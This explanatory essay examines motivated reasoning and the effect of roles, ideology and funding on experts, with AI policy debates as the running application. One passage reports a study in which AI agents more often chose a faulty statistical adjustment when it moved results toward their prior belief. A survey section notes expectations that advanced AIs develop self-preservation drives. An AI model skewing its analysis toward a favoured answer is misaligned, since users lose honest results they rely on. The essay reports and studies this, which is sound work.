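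Another method varies the order in which people receive information. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, so their order doesn't matter. A ratio of 1/4 followed by a ratio of 3 leads to the same odds as 3 followed by 1/4. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, built an experiment on this property. They gave participants real endorsements of ballot propositions and randomly varied which party the endorsements came from and when participants learned about them. If a party's endorsement makes people want to agree with that party, it should affect how they read the arguments that follow, but it cannot affect how they read earlier ones. A difference in final beliefs between people who learned of the endorsement early and those who learned of it late would then count against pure Bayesian updating. It would not prove a political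 motive by itself, because people may also forget early information or pay less attention as they get tired.

Researchers can also examine the steps by which someone reached a conclusion. This is rarely possible with people, but *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) did it with four AI agents, which leave a record of every analysis they run. Yang gave the agents identical medical data in every run and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer, changing only whether the exposure was labeled as alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination. All four agents had rated alcohol as the more likely cause beforehand, so a difference in their conclusions could have come from honest Bayesian reasoning.

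Yang built two kinds of dataset. In one, the exposure was harmful, but the harm appeared to shrink or vanish if an agent adjusted for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure. In the other, the exposure was harmless, but the same faulty adjustment made it look harmful. An agent that honestly believed the adjustment was right for vaccines and wrong for alcohol should have kept to that view in both kinds of dataset, while an agent protecting its prior conclusion would switch. The table gives the share of runs in which the last analysis included the faulty adjustment.

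| Agent | Harmful exposure, labelled alcohol | Harmful exposure, labelled vaccine | Harmless exposure, labelled alcohol | Harmless exposure, labelled vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% | 52% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4% | 52% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Three agents ended with the faulty adjustment more often when it moved the result towards what they already believed. This pattern was clearest in GLM-5.2, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not follow it. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive", and some of the differences are only a few percentage points.

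Like Kunda, Yang defines motivated reasoning as involving a directional goal, in this case protecting a prior belief. Yang infers that goal from the pattern of the agents' analyses, but confirmation bias could produce the same pattern. The reversal between the two datasets is still useful because it distinguishes a consistent view about method from a choice of method that depends on the answer. To apply the same test to the engineer, a critic would need to know which analyses she tried and abandoned, and how she would have treated the same methods if they had favoured licensing.

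## How role, ideology and funding affect what experts find

Randomly assigning people to work for AI companies or safety groups would let researchers measure how each job affects a person's views. Nobody assigns careers that way, but psychologists and economists have randomly assigned temporary roles, sometimes to paid professionals. As in the experiment with randomly assigned national teams, differences in prior belief cannot explain the results.

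### Roles assigned at random

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues used a lawsuit to study how people's roles affect their judgment. They gave 94 pairs of participants the file of a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One member of each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they bargained over a settlement. Delay cost both of them money. If they failed to agree, the defendant paid what a judge awarded. Participants also predicted the award and earned a bonus if they came close.

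In half of the pairs, people learned their role before they read the file. Plaintiffs then predicted an award about $18,500 higher than defendants did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. In the other half, people read the file first, and the gap was about $6,900, with only 6% failing to settle. Everyone knew their role by the time they bargained, so the extra failures came from having read the evidence as a party to the dispute. In a later experiment, the researchers asked some participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. Failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

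In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele surveyed experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assign them to argue for or against a motion. The debaters came to hold factual beliefs that suited their assigned side and grew more confident in its position. These effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after the debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments. They also persisted when the researchers increased the payment for accurate answers tenfold, which makes it unlikely that the debaters were only pretending.

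In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Some believed the prosecution had hired them, and others believed the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The gap was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires judgements about traits such as remorse, than on an instrument that mostly counts facts like age and past convictions. At its widest, the gap was about 0.85 of a standard deviation.

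Murrie's experiment shows that a client can affect an expert's score, but it is less clear how. Some of the experts may have learned something from their short meeting with a lawyer from their supposed side, and others may have knowingly skewed their scores to please a client. Whatever the cause, if the difference between the two instruments carries over to AI, a consultant who judges whether a company's safety framework is "adequate" has more room to favour the client than one who counts the incidents the company reported.

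These experiments show that a role can change what people, even experts, believe or report. They do not show how much of the disagreement between AI companies and their critics comes from roles. The participants had their roles for hours or days. A career lasts longer and pays better, which could make the effect larger, but it also brings feedback and a reputation to protect, which could make it smaller.

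Other experimenters have randomised a study's conclusion instead of the reader's role. Borjas and Breznau (2026) describe two examples in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. In 1975 Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. In one version the activists had higher well-being than other students, and in the other they had lower well-being. Left-leaning psychologists ranked the manuscript higher when it reported that the activists had higher well-being. Norwegian researchers who reviewed a fictitious study of majority-minority relations also judged its design to be better when its conclusion suited the liberal left. These experiments show that the conclusion affected the review, but honest prior beliefs could explain this, as they could for the licensing study above.

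### One dataset, 71 teams and 1,253 models

Ideology might also affect research before it reaches reviewers, when analysts choose what to measure and how. Borjas and Breznau looked for this effect in a many-analyst study, in which separate teams answer the same question with the same data, which reveals the effect of their choices.

Breznau and two colleagues had begun that study in 2018. They had 158 researchers in 71 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and unemployment benefits. Each team first reproduced an earlier analysis of 17 European countries, which had found no effect, and then extended it however it thought best. Before any analysis, the researchers said on a scale from 0 to 6 whether their country should toughen or relax its immigration laws.

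The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models. The organisers converted each result into the change in the probability that someone supports government provision of these programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates differed depending on who did the analysis. The lowest tenth showed support falling by at least 7.1 percentage points, and the highest tenth showed it rising by at least 5.2.

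George Borjas, a Harvard economist, later used the public data to examine whether the researchers' own views explained some of this spread. He and Breznau classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members scored 5 or 6. Of the remaining teams, they classed those with at least one member who scored 1 or 2 as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. This gave 31 pro-immigration teams, 9 anti-immigration teams and 31 moderate ones.

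The raw differences are small. The average estimate was 0.014 for models from pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The difference is clearer at the extremes. About 12% of models from anti-immigration teams gave a strongly negative and statistically significant result, compared with about 3% from pro-immigration teams.

After adjusting for the teams' backgrounds, Borjas and Breznau put the difference between pro- and anti-immigration teams at 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. This headline figure is much larger than the raw gap. Their *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) give the steps between the two numbers, with slightly more rounding.

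| How the gap is calculated | Pro-immigration minus anti-immigration | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 0.033 | not given |
| Models weighted so that prolific teams do not dominate | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Also adjusting for academic discipline | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Also adjusting for statistical skill and topic experience | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Also adjusting for team size | 0.08 | 0.03 |

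Most of the increase comes from adjusting for discipline. This can happen if a discipline's usual methods push results one way while its members' politics push them the other. Suppose that political scientists' methods give estimates 0.08 higher than sociologists' methods do, and that within each discipline pro-immigration teams find estimates 0.08 higher than anti-immigration teams. Pro-immigration sociologists might average 0 and anti-immigration sociologists −0.08, while the two groups of political scientists average 0.08 and 0. If three quarters of the pro-immigration teams are sociologists and three quarters of the anti-immigration teams are political scientists, the overall averages are

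pro-immigration: 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02

anti-immigration: 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−0.08) = −0.02

The raw gap is then 0.04, half the gap within each discipline, and adjusting for discipline recovers the full 0.08. This example uses invented numbers to show that the adjustment can be right. Whether it was right for these 71 teams depends on how Borjas and Breznau sorted them into disciplines.

Even if the adjustment is right, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A standard error of 0.031 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the effect could be small or large, and that the original experiment was not designed to test for ideology.

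### Whether ideology acts through the choice of model

Breznau and his original colleagues had concluded, after adjusting for the methods each team used, that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and a co-author explain in City Journal why this adjustment could hide an effect of ideology. If ideology leads teams to choose different methods, teams that use the same method will get similar results whatever their ideology. Similarly, a study of whether doctors' beliefs affect their patients would find little if it compared only doctors who prescribed the same drug.

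Borjas and Breznau trace most of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine attitudes to different programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants already present or by new arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the grouping of people within countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

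The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau replaced each model's estimate with the average for all the models that used the same combination, then recalculated the gap between the two kinds of team. The new gap was 0.058, or 68% of the original 0.085. With a different measure of ideology, the share was 54%.

The 68% is partly circular. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of the five choices with the lowest average results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. In those cases the average is calculated from the same results it is meant to explain, so it cannot separate the effect of the five choices from that of anything else the teams did. The calculation shows that teams with different politics used different methods and got different results, but it doesn't show that the methods caused two thirds of the difference.

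The data also cannot show why a team settled on its model, because Borjas and Breznau had no record of the models that teams tried and dropped. They suggest that researchers may stop trying models once they have an appealing result that makes a good story, much as people in the card experiment stopped checking when they liked the answer. They do not claim that anyone deliberately searched for a welcome result.

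Unlike most studies of political bias, this one measured researchers' policy preferences separately from their expectations about whether immigration reduces support for social programmes. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08, and adjusting for expectations reduced the gap only from 0.085 to 0.084. If the gap is real, different expectations do not explain it, though different beliefs about which methods are sound still might.

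Other participants scored each model's design without seeing the results or knowing whose it was. Moderate teams got the best average score, at 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau read this as a sign that ideology on either side lowers research quality. Reviewers may instead have preferred conventional designs, which are not always better.

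### The argument over four teams

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. Their main objection is that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

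The four teams stayed in the dataset but had no influence on the estimated effect of ideology because of how Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with the critics, explains that each team was the only one in its category. Adjusting for a category with one member fits that member's average exactly, whatever its politics, and leaves nothing for ideology to explain.

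Auspurg and Brüderl also objected that Borjas and Breznau had constructed the outcome and weighted the models differently from Breznau's earlier paper on the same data. With the earlier choices, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. In a part of their comment quoted in the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl warned that an association that appears only after adjustment often means the model is wrong, and that Borjas and Breznau had not explained why discipline should hide the effect of ideology. Of the 84 models that Auspurg and Brüderl estimated, 81 showed no significant effect, and the other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

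In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (Institute for Replication Discussion Paper 304), Borjas and Breznau (2026) answered that the claim of a coding error was "simply false". They saw nothing in the comment that required correction, and pointed out that they had already acknowledged the small sample and the limits of reusing old data.

They have a reasonable case against the word "error", since sorting teams into narrow categories is a choice, not a mistake. Their supplement also reports a gap of 0.068, with a standard error of 0.028, when they adjust only for the discipline of each team's lead author. But whatever the coding is called, a finding about 71 teams is fragile if it depends on whether four of them count. The small number of anti-immigration teams made such fragility likely.

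Both sides also appeal to the number of models they ran. Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 variants of their analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, at a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.10). These totals are weak evidence because each side chose which variants to include and all the variants use the same 71 teams. Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) summarises Auspurg's own similar argument that a few well-justified models test robustness better than billions of regressions. By that standard, neither 88% of 883 nor 81 of 84 should be treated as strong evidence until someone has justified the adjustment for discipline.

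The dispute then turned to motives. In the preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) noted that Auspurg and Brüderl had checked more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, and suggested that this record might itself reflect bias. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) provide a rough base rate. They reanalysed 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals and found that 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. If each study had a 28% chance of failing, the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.28¹⁰, or about three in a million. That calculation assumes that the critics picked studies at random, but most people write a critical comment only when they already suspect a problem, so the record could be a selection effect. Brodeur and colleagues also report that more experienced teams found less robustness, so results seem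 to depend partly on who does the checking.

Others made the charge against Borjas, including Smith (2026), who wrote in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Cite George Borjas* that Borjas "simply wants to conclude that immigration is bad". Neither accusation helps decide whether the four teams should count.

The statistician Andrew Gelman criticised the reply on different grounds. His *The new rule in economics* (2026) points out that one of its tables marks results with a star, the usual sign of statistical significance, when p is below 0.20. The usual threshold is 0.05, although economists often mark results below 0.10. He thinks a result that misses a threshold can still have value, since even an estimate one standard error from zero is some evidence of direction, provided nobody selected it for that reason. He would have preferred the authors to say openly that their data are noisy.

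Nobody disputes that 71 teams with the same data and question reached estimates that pointed in opposite directions. The claim that ideology explains part of this spread is now plausible but weakly supported. The unadjusted gap of 0.05 is in the direction Borjas and Breznau expected, but with a standard error of 0.03 it is compatible with no effect.

It is also unclear which answer a researcher who favours immigration would want. A reader of the blog post says that some libertarians like immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for social programmes. A test of ideology in AI research would face the same problem. A defender of open-weight models might welcome a finding that they are powerful, because powerful models are more useful, or fear it, because they are also more dangerous.

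### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine has much better data on funding, because companies have sponsored thousands of trials of products that others have also tested. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the Cochrane Collaboration, combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

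Sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions were more likely not to match their results. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show a difference.

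The sponsored studies did not look worse on standard measures of quality, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor can influence a result without breaking any of the usual rules, for example by testing its drug against a weak dose of a rival's. Stephan Heres and colleagues reported results consistent with this in a 2006 review of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-sponsored trials. Rival companies had sponsored trials comparing the same drugs, so some of these results contradicted one another.

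Lundh's figures describe an association, because nobody assigned the sponsors at random. Companies may test products they have good reason to expect will work, and they may leave disappointing trials unpublished. The antipsychotic trials are harder to explain by product choice, because the companies' drugs cannot each be better than the others.

Knowing that sponsored trials report favourable results 1.27 times as often as independent ones does not tell a reader how much to discount them. Suppose independent trials favour 60% of drugs that work and 20% of drugs that do not, giving a favourable result a likelihood ratio of 3. If sponsorship multiplies both rates by 1.27, they become 76% and 25%, and the likelihood ratio is still 3. A reader should then trust a favourable sponsored trial as much as an independent one. Now suppose half of all drugs work and sponsorship adds favourable results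 only for the drugs that do not. To produce the same overall increase, the 20% must rise to about 42%. The likelihood ratio falls to 60/42, or about 1.4, so a favourable result is only weak evidence that the drug works. The right discount therefore depends on how many of the extra favourable results are for drugs that do not work.

### Who pays for AI policy research

AI policy research gets its funding from technology companies, philanthropists worried about catastrophic risk, and foundations with other priorities. Think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and CSIS have listed large technology companies among their donors. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the technology industry's funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's. Among computer science faculty at four leading North American universities, they found that more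 than half of those whose funding they could establish had received money from large technology companies. This shows that the conflict of interest is common, but it doesn't establish whether the funding affects findings.

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and in 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the research organisation RAND. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another large funder of work on extinction risk.

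Industry money and safety money overlap. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. A researcher who depends on either donor could therefore have reason both to emphasise catastrophic risk and to favour rules that Anthropic could accept. A study that sorted all funding into "industry" and "safety" would miss this overlap.

Research that suits other governance models also has sponsors. Meta, which has released many open-weight models, commissioned a 2025 report from the Linux Foundation on the economic benefits of open-source AI. Charles Koch's philanthropic network has long supported institutes sceptical of regulation, such as the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In 2025 a group of foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar pledged $500 million to make AI serve people and communities. Industry has also funded research on present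 harms, including work on fairness in AI that Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly funded from 2019.

No published study appears to have compared the conclusions of AI policy research by funder, as Lundh and colleagues did for drug trials. Critics of particular donors have pointed to individual reports that suit those donors, but a report's conclusions can match its funder's views for several reasons. The funder may have changed what the researchers concluded, chosen researchers who already agreed with it, or paid for work on a question whose answer was likely to help it. A donor who funds ten studies of catastrophic misuse and no studies of the benefits of open release could skew the literature even if all ten were flawless.

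In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the conclusions of 106 review articles on passive smoking with their authors' ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Differences in article quality did not explain this. Researchers could begin to fill the gap by coding reports on licensing or open weights in the same way, provided the coders did not know who had paid for them.

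Such a count would still not show whether funding changed authors' conclusions or funders chose authors who already held them. To separate the two, researchers could follow the same authors before and after a grant, or compare applicants who narrowly won funding with applicants who narrowly missed it. The second comparison is close to random assignment, because small differences in score near the cut-off are partly luck. It requires funders to release their records of rejected applicants, including those who sent good proposals but expected findings the funder would not welcome.

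### A many-analyst study of open-weight release

Open-weight release would be a good subject for a many-analyst study, because people with different commitments disagree about how much risk it adds. "Added risk" is too vague for 100 teams to estimate, so the organisers would have to give every team the same measurable question. They might ask how many more of 1,000 novices could complete a set of simulated cyberattacks if a model's weights were public than if the developer offered it only through its own servers. The answer would bear on the dispute but would not settle whether release is wise, since it would leave out the benefits and most other dangers.

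The main dataset could come from a trial that assigns novices at random to an internet search engine, a hosted model with its safeguards in place, or an open-weight model they may modify. The organisers would record every attempt, how long it took and whether it worked. They could add developers' reports of misuse, download figures, and how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. The result a team hopes for could influence how it treats novices who gave up, how it combines easy attacks with hard ones, and whether it puts a modified model in the same category as the original.

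The organisers should also simulate a second dataset, so that they know the true effect and can measure how far each group's average is from it. In the immigration study, nobody could say which teams were wrong, because the real effect was unknown. The organisers could also swap the labels "hosted" and "open-weight" for a random half of the teams, much as Yang relabelled the exposure for AI agents, to see whether a team's methods depend on which answer it favours. They would need to tell the teams in advance that some of the data were artificial, but not which.

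The number of teams matters more than the number of models. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of n₁ and n₂ teams at the usual 5% level, the difference has to be at least about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations. With 9 anti-immigration and 31 pro-immigration teams, that is 1.06 standard deviations, which is larger than the widest gap among Murrie's forensic experts. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the organisers would need about 63 teams in each group. Comparing safety advocates, company staff, defenders of open models, opponents of regulation and critics focused on present harms would take about 315 teams. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, recruited 146 teams with their colleagues, so a comparison of two groups is realistic and a comparison of five would be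 ambitious.

Before the teams see any data, each member should state:

- a preferred policy on open-weight release, and which result would help the case for it
- a best guess at the answer, with a range
- how far they trust AI companies, safety organisations and open-model developers as sources
- how they would weigh a successful attack against the benefits of open access
- their discipline, employer, funders and shares in AI companies

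With the best guesses, the organisers could compare people who want different answers but expect the same one. The organisers should also publish their analysis plan before they have the results, including how they will sort disciplines and how they will handle the only team in a category. If a supporter and a critic of the bias hypothesis both sign the plan, they will have less to argue about afterwards.

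Stated preferences are not assigned at random, so the organisers would need to assign a motive at random. They could tell every team that it will later write a short brief for or against open release, with a prize for the most persuasive brief, and choose each team's side by lot. Half the teams would learn their side before analysing the data and half after submitting their estimates, as in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiment. If, among the teams told early, those assigned to argue for release found less added risk than those assigned to argue against it, the assignment would have caused the difference.

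Software could record every model a team runs, which would fill the gap Borjas and Breznau identified in their data. The teams could also repeat the task under tighter rules. Huntington-Klein and Portner had each team do the same task three times, to separate the effects of data cleaning, research design and the interpretation of the question. If the political differences disappeared once every team used the same cleaned data, the cleaning must have produced them.

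Each team should submit its numerical estimate separately from its policy conclusion. *Reply to Mathur et al*, which defends the original immigration study, reports that the best available predictor of a team's stated conclusion, the share of its results that were statistically significant, explained only 25% of the variation in conclusions. Two teams studying open weights might likewise both estimate 20 extra successful attacks per 1,000 novices but give opposite advice. If their earlier answers show that they weigh attacks against access differently, their values may explain the disagreement. If they gave the same weights beforehand and still disagree, the organisers should look at how each team got from its estimate to its advice.

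## Whether AI experts' policy views follow their wider commitments

Until someone runs a study like that, the most direct evidence about AI experts comes from surveys that ask what they believe about AI and what they want done about it. The two tend to go together. Experts who want faster progress, for example, also tend to think that AI is easy to control. A critic might take this as proof that they believe what suits them, but there are at least four explanations:

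- **Influence:** experts' commitments shape their beliefs. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company comes to doubt that AI is dangerous.
- **Career choice:** experts' beliefs shape their commitments. A student who thinks AI is dangerous takes a job in AI safety.
- **A common cause:** something else, such as training, shapes both. A degree in machine learning leads people to jobs in industry and also teaches them to see AI as ordinary software.
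- **Deference:** experts adopt the views of colleagues they trust, without examining every question themselves.

Motivated reasoning is mainly a form of influence, although people can also choose whom to trust because they like what they hear.

### Two clusters of belief

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked when they wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) built, defining it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He also asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Experts who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave it 1.8.

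The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", experts thought AIs could be turned off, future AIs would have no goals of their own, and people overstate catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", experts expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

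Good reasoning would produce some of these links. If people can switch AI off, it makes sense to worry less about it and to want it sooner. Links between largely unrelated claims are more suspicious. Experts' views on whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" were also strongly correlated with their other beliefs, yet how long AGI takes to build has little bearing on whether we could switch it off afterwards. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger has a reason to accept both claims, but a student who learned both from the same professor would accept them too, so even this correlation is not enough to establish motivated reasoning.

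Field also compared experts by occupation. The table gives average agreement with five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
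| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differed sharply from everyone else on most of these statements, but industry staff and academics gave similar answers. If commercial interest strongly affected industry staff, they should dismiss the danger more than academics do on every statement. Industry staff were more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but less likely to think that AIs can always be turned off, and they were the least likely of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time.

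These comparisons rest on about 14 industry staff and only seven safety researchers, judging by the percentages and averages that Field reports. If each group's answers vary as much as the whole sample's, the gap of 0.30 between industry staff and academics on whether risks are overstated has a standard error of about 0.36, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap of 1.64 between safety researchers and academics on turning AIs off is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey, so their answers may be more representative of that fellowship than of safety researchers in general.

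Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. He acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The low response rate could also exaggerate the two clusters, because people with strong views on either side have more reason to fill in a survey than people who are unsure.

### How experts argue in public

A survey shows which answers go together, but not the reasoning that connects them. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong tried to trace that reasoning in *Why They Disagree* (2026). They collected what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, said about the risks of AI between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each argument into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. The models also supplied premises that the argument needed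 but the speaker left unstated. This mattered most for value judgements, since speakers left about 42% of them unstated.

Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for root disagreements, which are those that do not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. The table gives the share of root disagreements of each main type. Bracketed figures are the shares expected if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

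| Type of disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Current facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Value judgements | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

Speakers discussing extinction cited many facts but seldom disputed the ones others cited. About two thirds of their root disagreements were about what will happen or what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could limit the damage done by a bad one.

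Values played a larger role in arguments about companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, argued that talking to an AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits but doubted that a relationship with a machine provides what people value in a human one. The evidence for this difference between the debates is weaker than it appears in the table, because the companionship debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions and the extra disagreement over values and definitions was not statistically significant. Causal claims were still the largest source of disagreement.

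The results from Koçak and colleagues count against the idea that the public dispute over extinction is mainly a clash of values. So do those of an earlier adversarial collaboration, in which opposing experts worked together for months. But Koçak and colleagues sorted speakers by how optimistic they were about a risk, rather than by the governance model they preferred. Two people who agree about the danger of AI may still disagree about whether a licence's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

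The study also provides little evidence about why speakers hold their views. Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasoning people express "need not coincide with the private reasoning that produced an opinion". Kunda argued that people look for a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so a motivated reasoner would cite facts and causes too. The finding that experts argue about causes is therefore about equally likely whether their reasoning is motivated or honest.

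Causal claims and forecasts about superintelligence are much harder to check than current facts. Because the evidence is thin, honest experts would disagree most about these claims, and their wishes could most easily influence their judgment. Murrie's forensic experts likewise diverged more when judging a person's character than when mostly counting facts. A researcher looking for motivated reasoning about extinction should therefore start with estimates of how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

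### What employers and politics predict

An expert's job is a more concrete commitment than a general attitude to technology. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), Cian O'Donovan, Sarp Gurakan and colleagues at University College London compared researchers at universities with those at companies. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

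The survey's best-known result comes from an open question about what worried each researcher most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Larger shares named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%), and another 4% named alignment and control. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a post about the survey, Karanam adds that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and industry.

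This figure does not measure how likely researchers think extinction is. Field reports that in an AI Impacts survey of thousands of AI researchers, about 40% gave more than a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes. Someone can give that answer and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading. Each headline figure suits the team that produced it. O'Donovan and colleagues say AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and they themselves want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. The two teams need not have been biased, since they asked different questions. But an advocate can accurately quote whichever figure helps her case.

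Researchers' views on training data are a better test of their employers' influence, because AI companies have a lot of money at stake. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether companies should need creators' explicit permission before training models on their text or images. Among academics, 47% said yes, compared with 43% of industry researchers, and the two groups' responses did not differ significantly. If working for a company strongly inclined people towards rules that save companies money, the gap should be larger.

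Other differences between the sectors were also small or mixed. Researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and almost none of them named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2% of those at universities. Both results are convenient for the industry, but company researchers were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and job losses (9% against 7%), which are less convenient. This comparison groups staff at leading AI developers with researchers at every other kind of company, so it could miss a strong effect among people who own shares in a developer.

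About half of the respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. These respondents were more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1%). In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon tended to have little concern about catastrophe. The two findings are compatible if some of the people who expect AGI welcome it and others fear it. A single scale from optimist to doomer would put these two groups at opposite ends, although they agree that AGI is coming.

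Luye Bao compared AI scientists' views with their politics in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Bao analysed responses that 2,199 AI scientists in the United States gave in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The scientists rated how likely AI was to have effects such as strengthening the economy, improving health, worsening inequality and threatening personal liberty.

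Scientists who were more conservative on social and economic issues expected fewer risks and more benefits. In Bao's model, a scientist at the conservative extreme on both kinds of issue would rate the risks about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than a similar scientist at the liberal extreme, and the benefits about 0.8 points higher, but few of the scientists were very conservative. Politics, attitudes to science, news habits, discipline, age and gender together explained only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk and 12% in perceived benefit.

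The strongest predictor of how much benefit scientists expected from AI was their belief in science, not their politics. Those who believed more firmly that science is the best way to understand the world and produce reliable knowledge expected more benefits. This belief is also a commitment, and people in AI companies, safety organisations and universities often share it.

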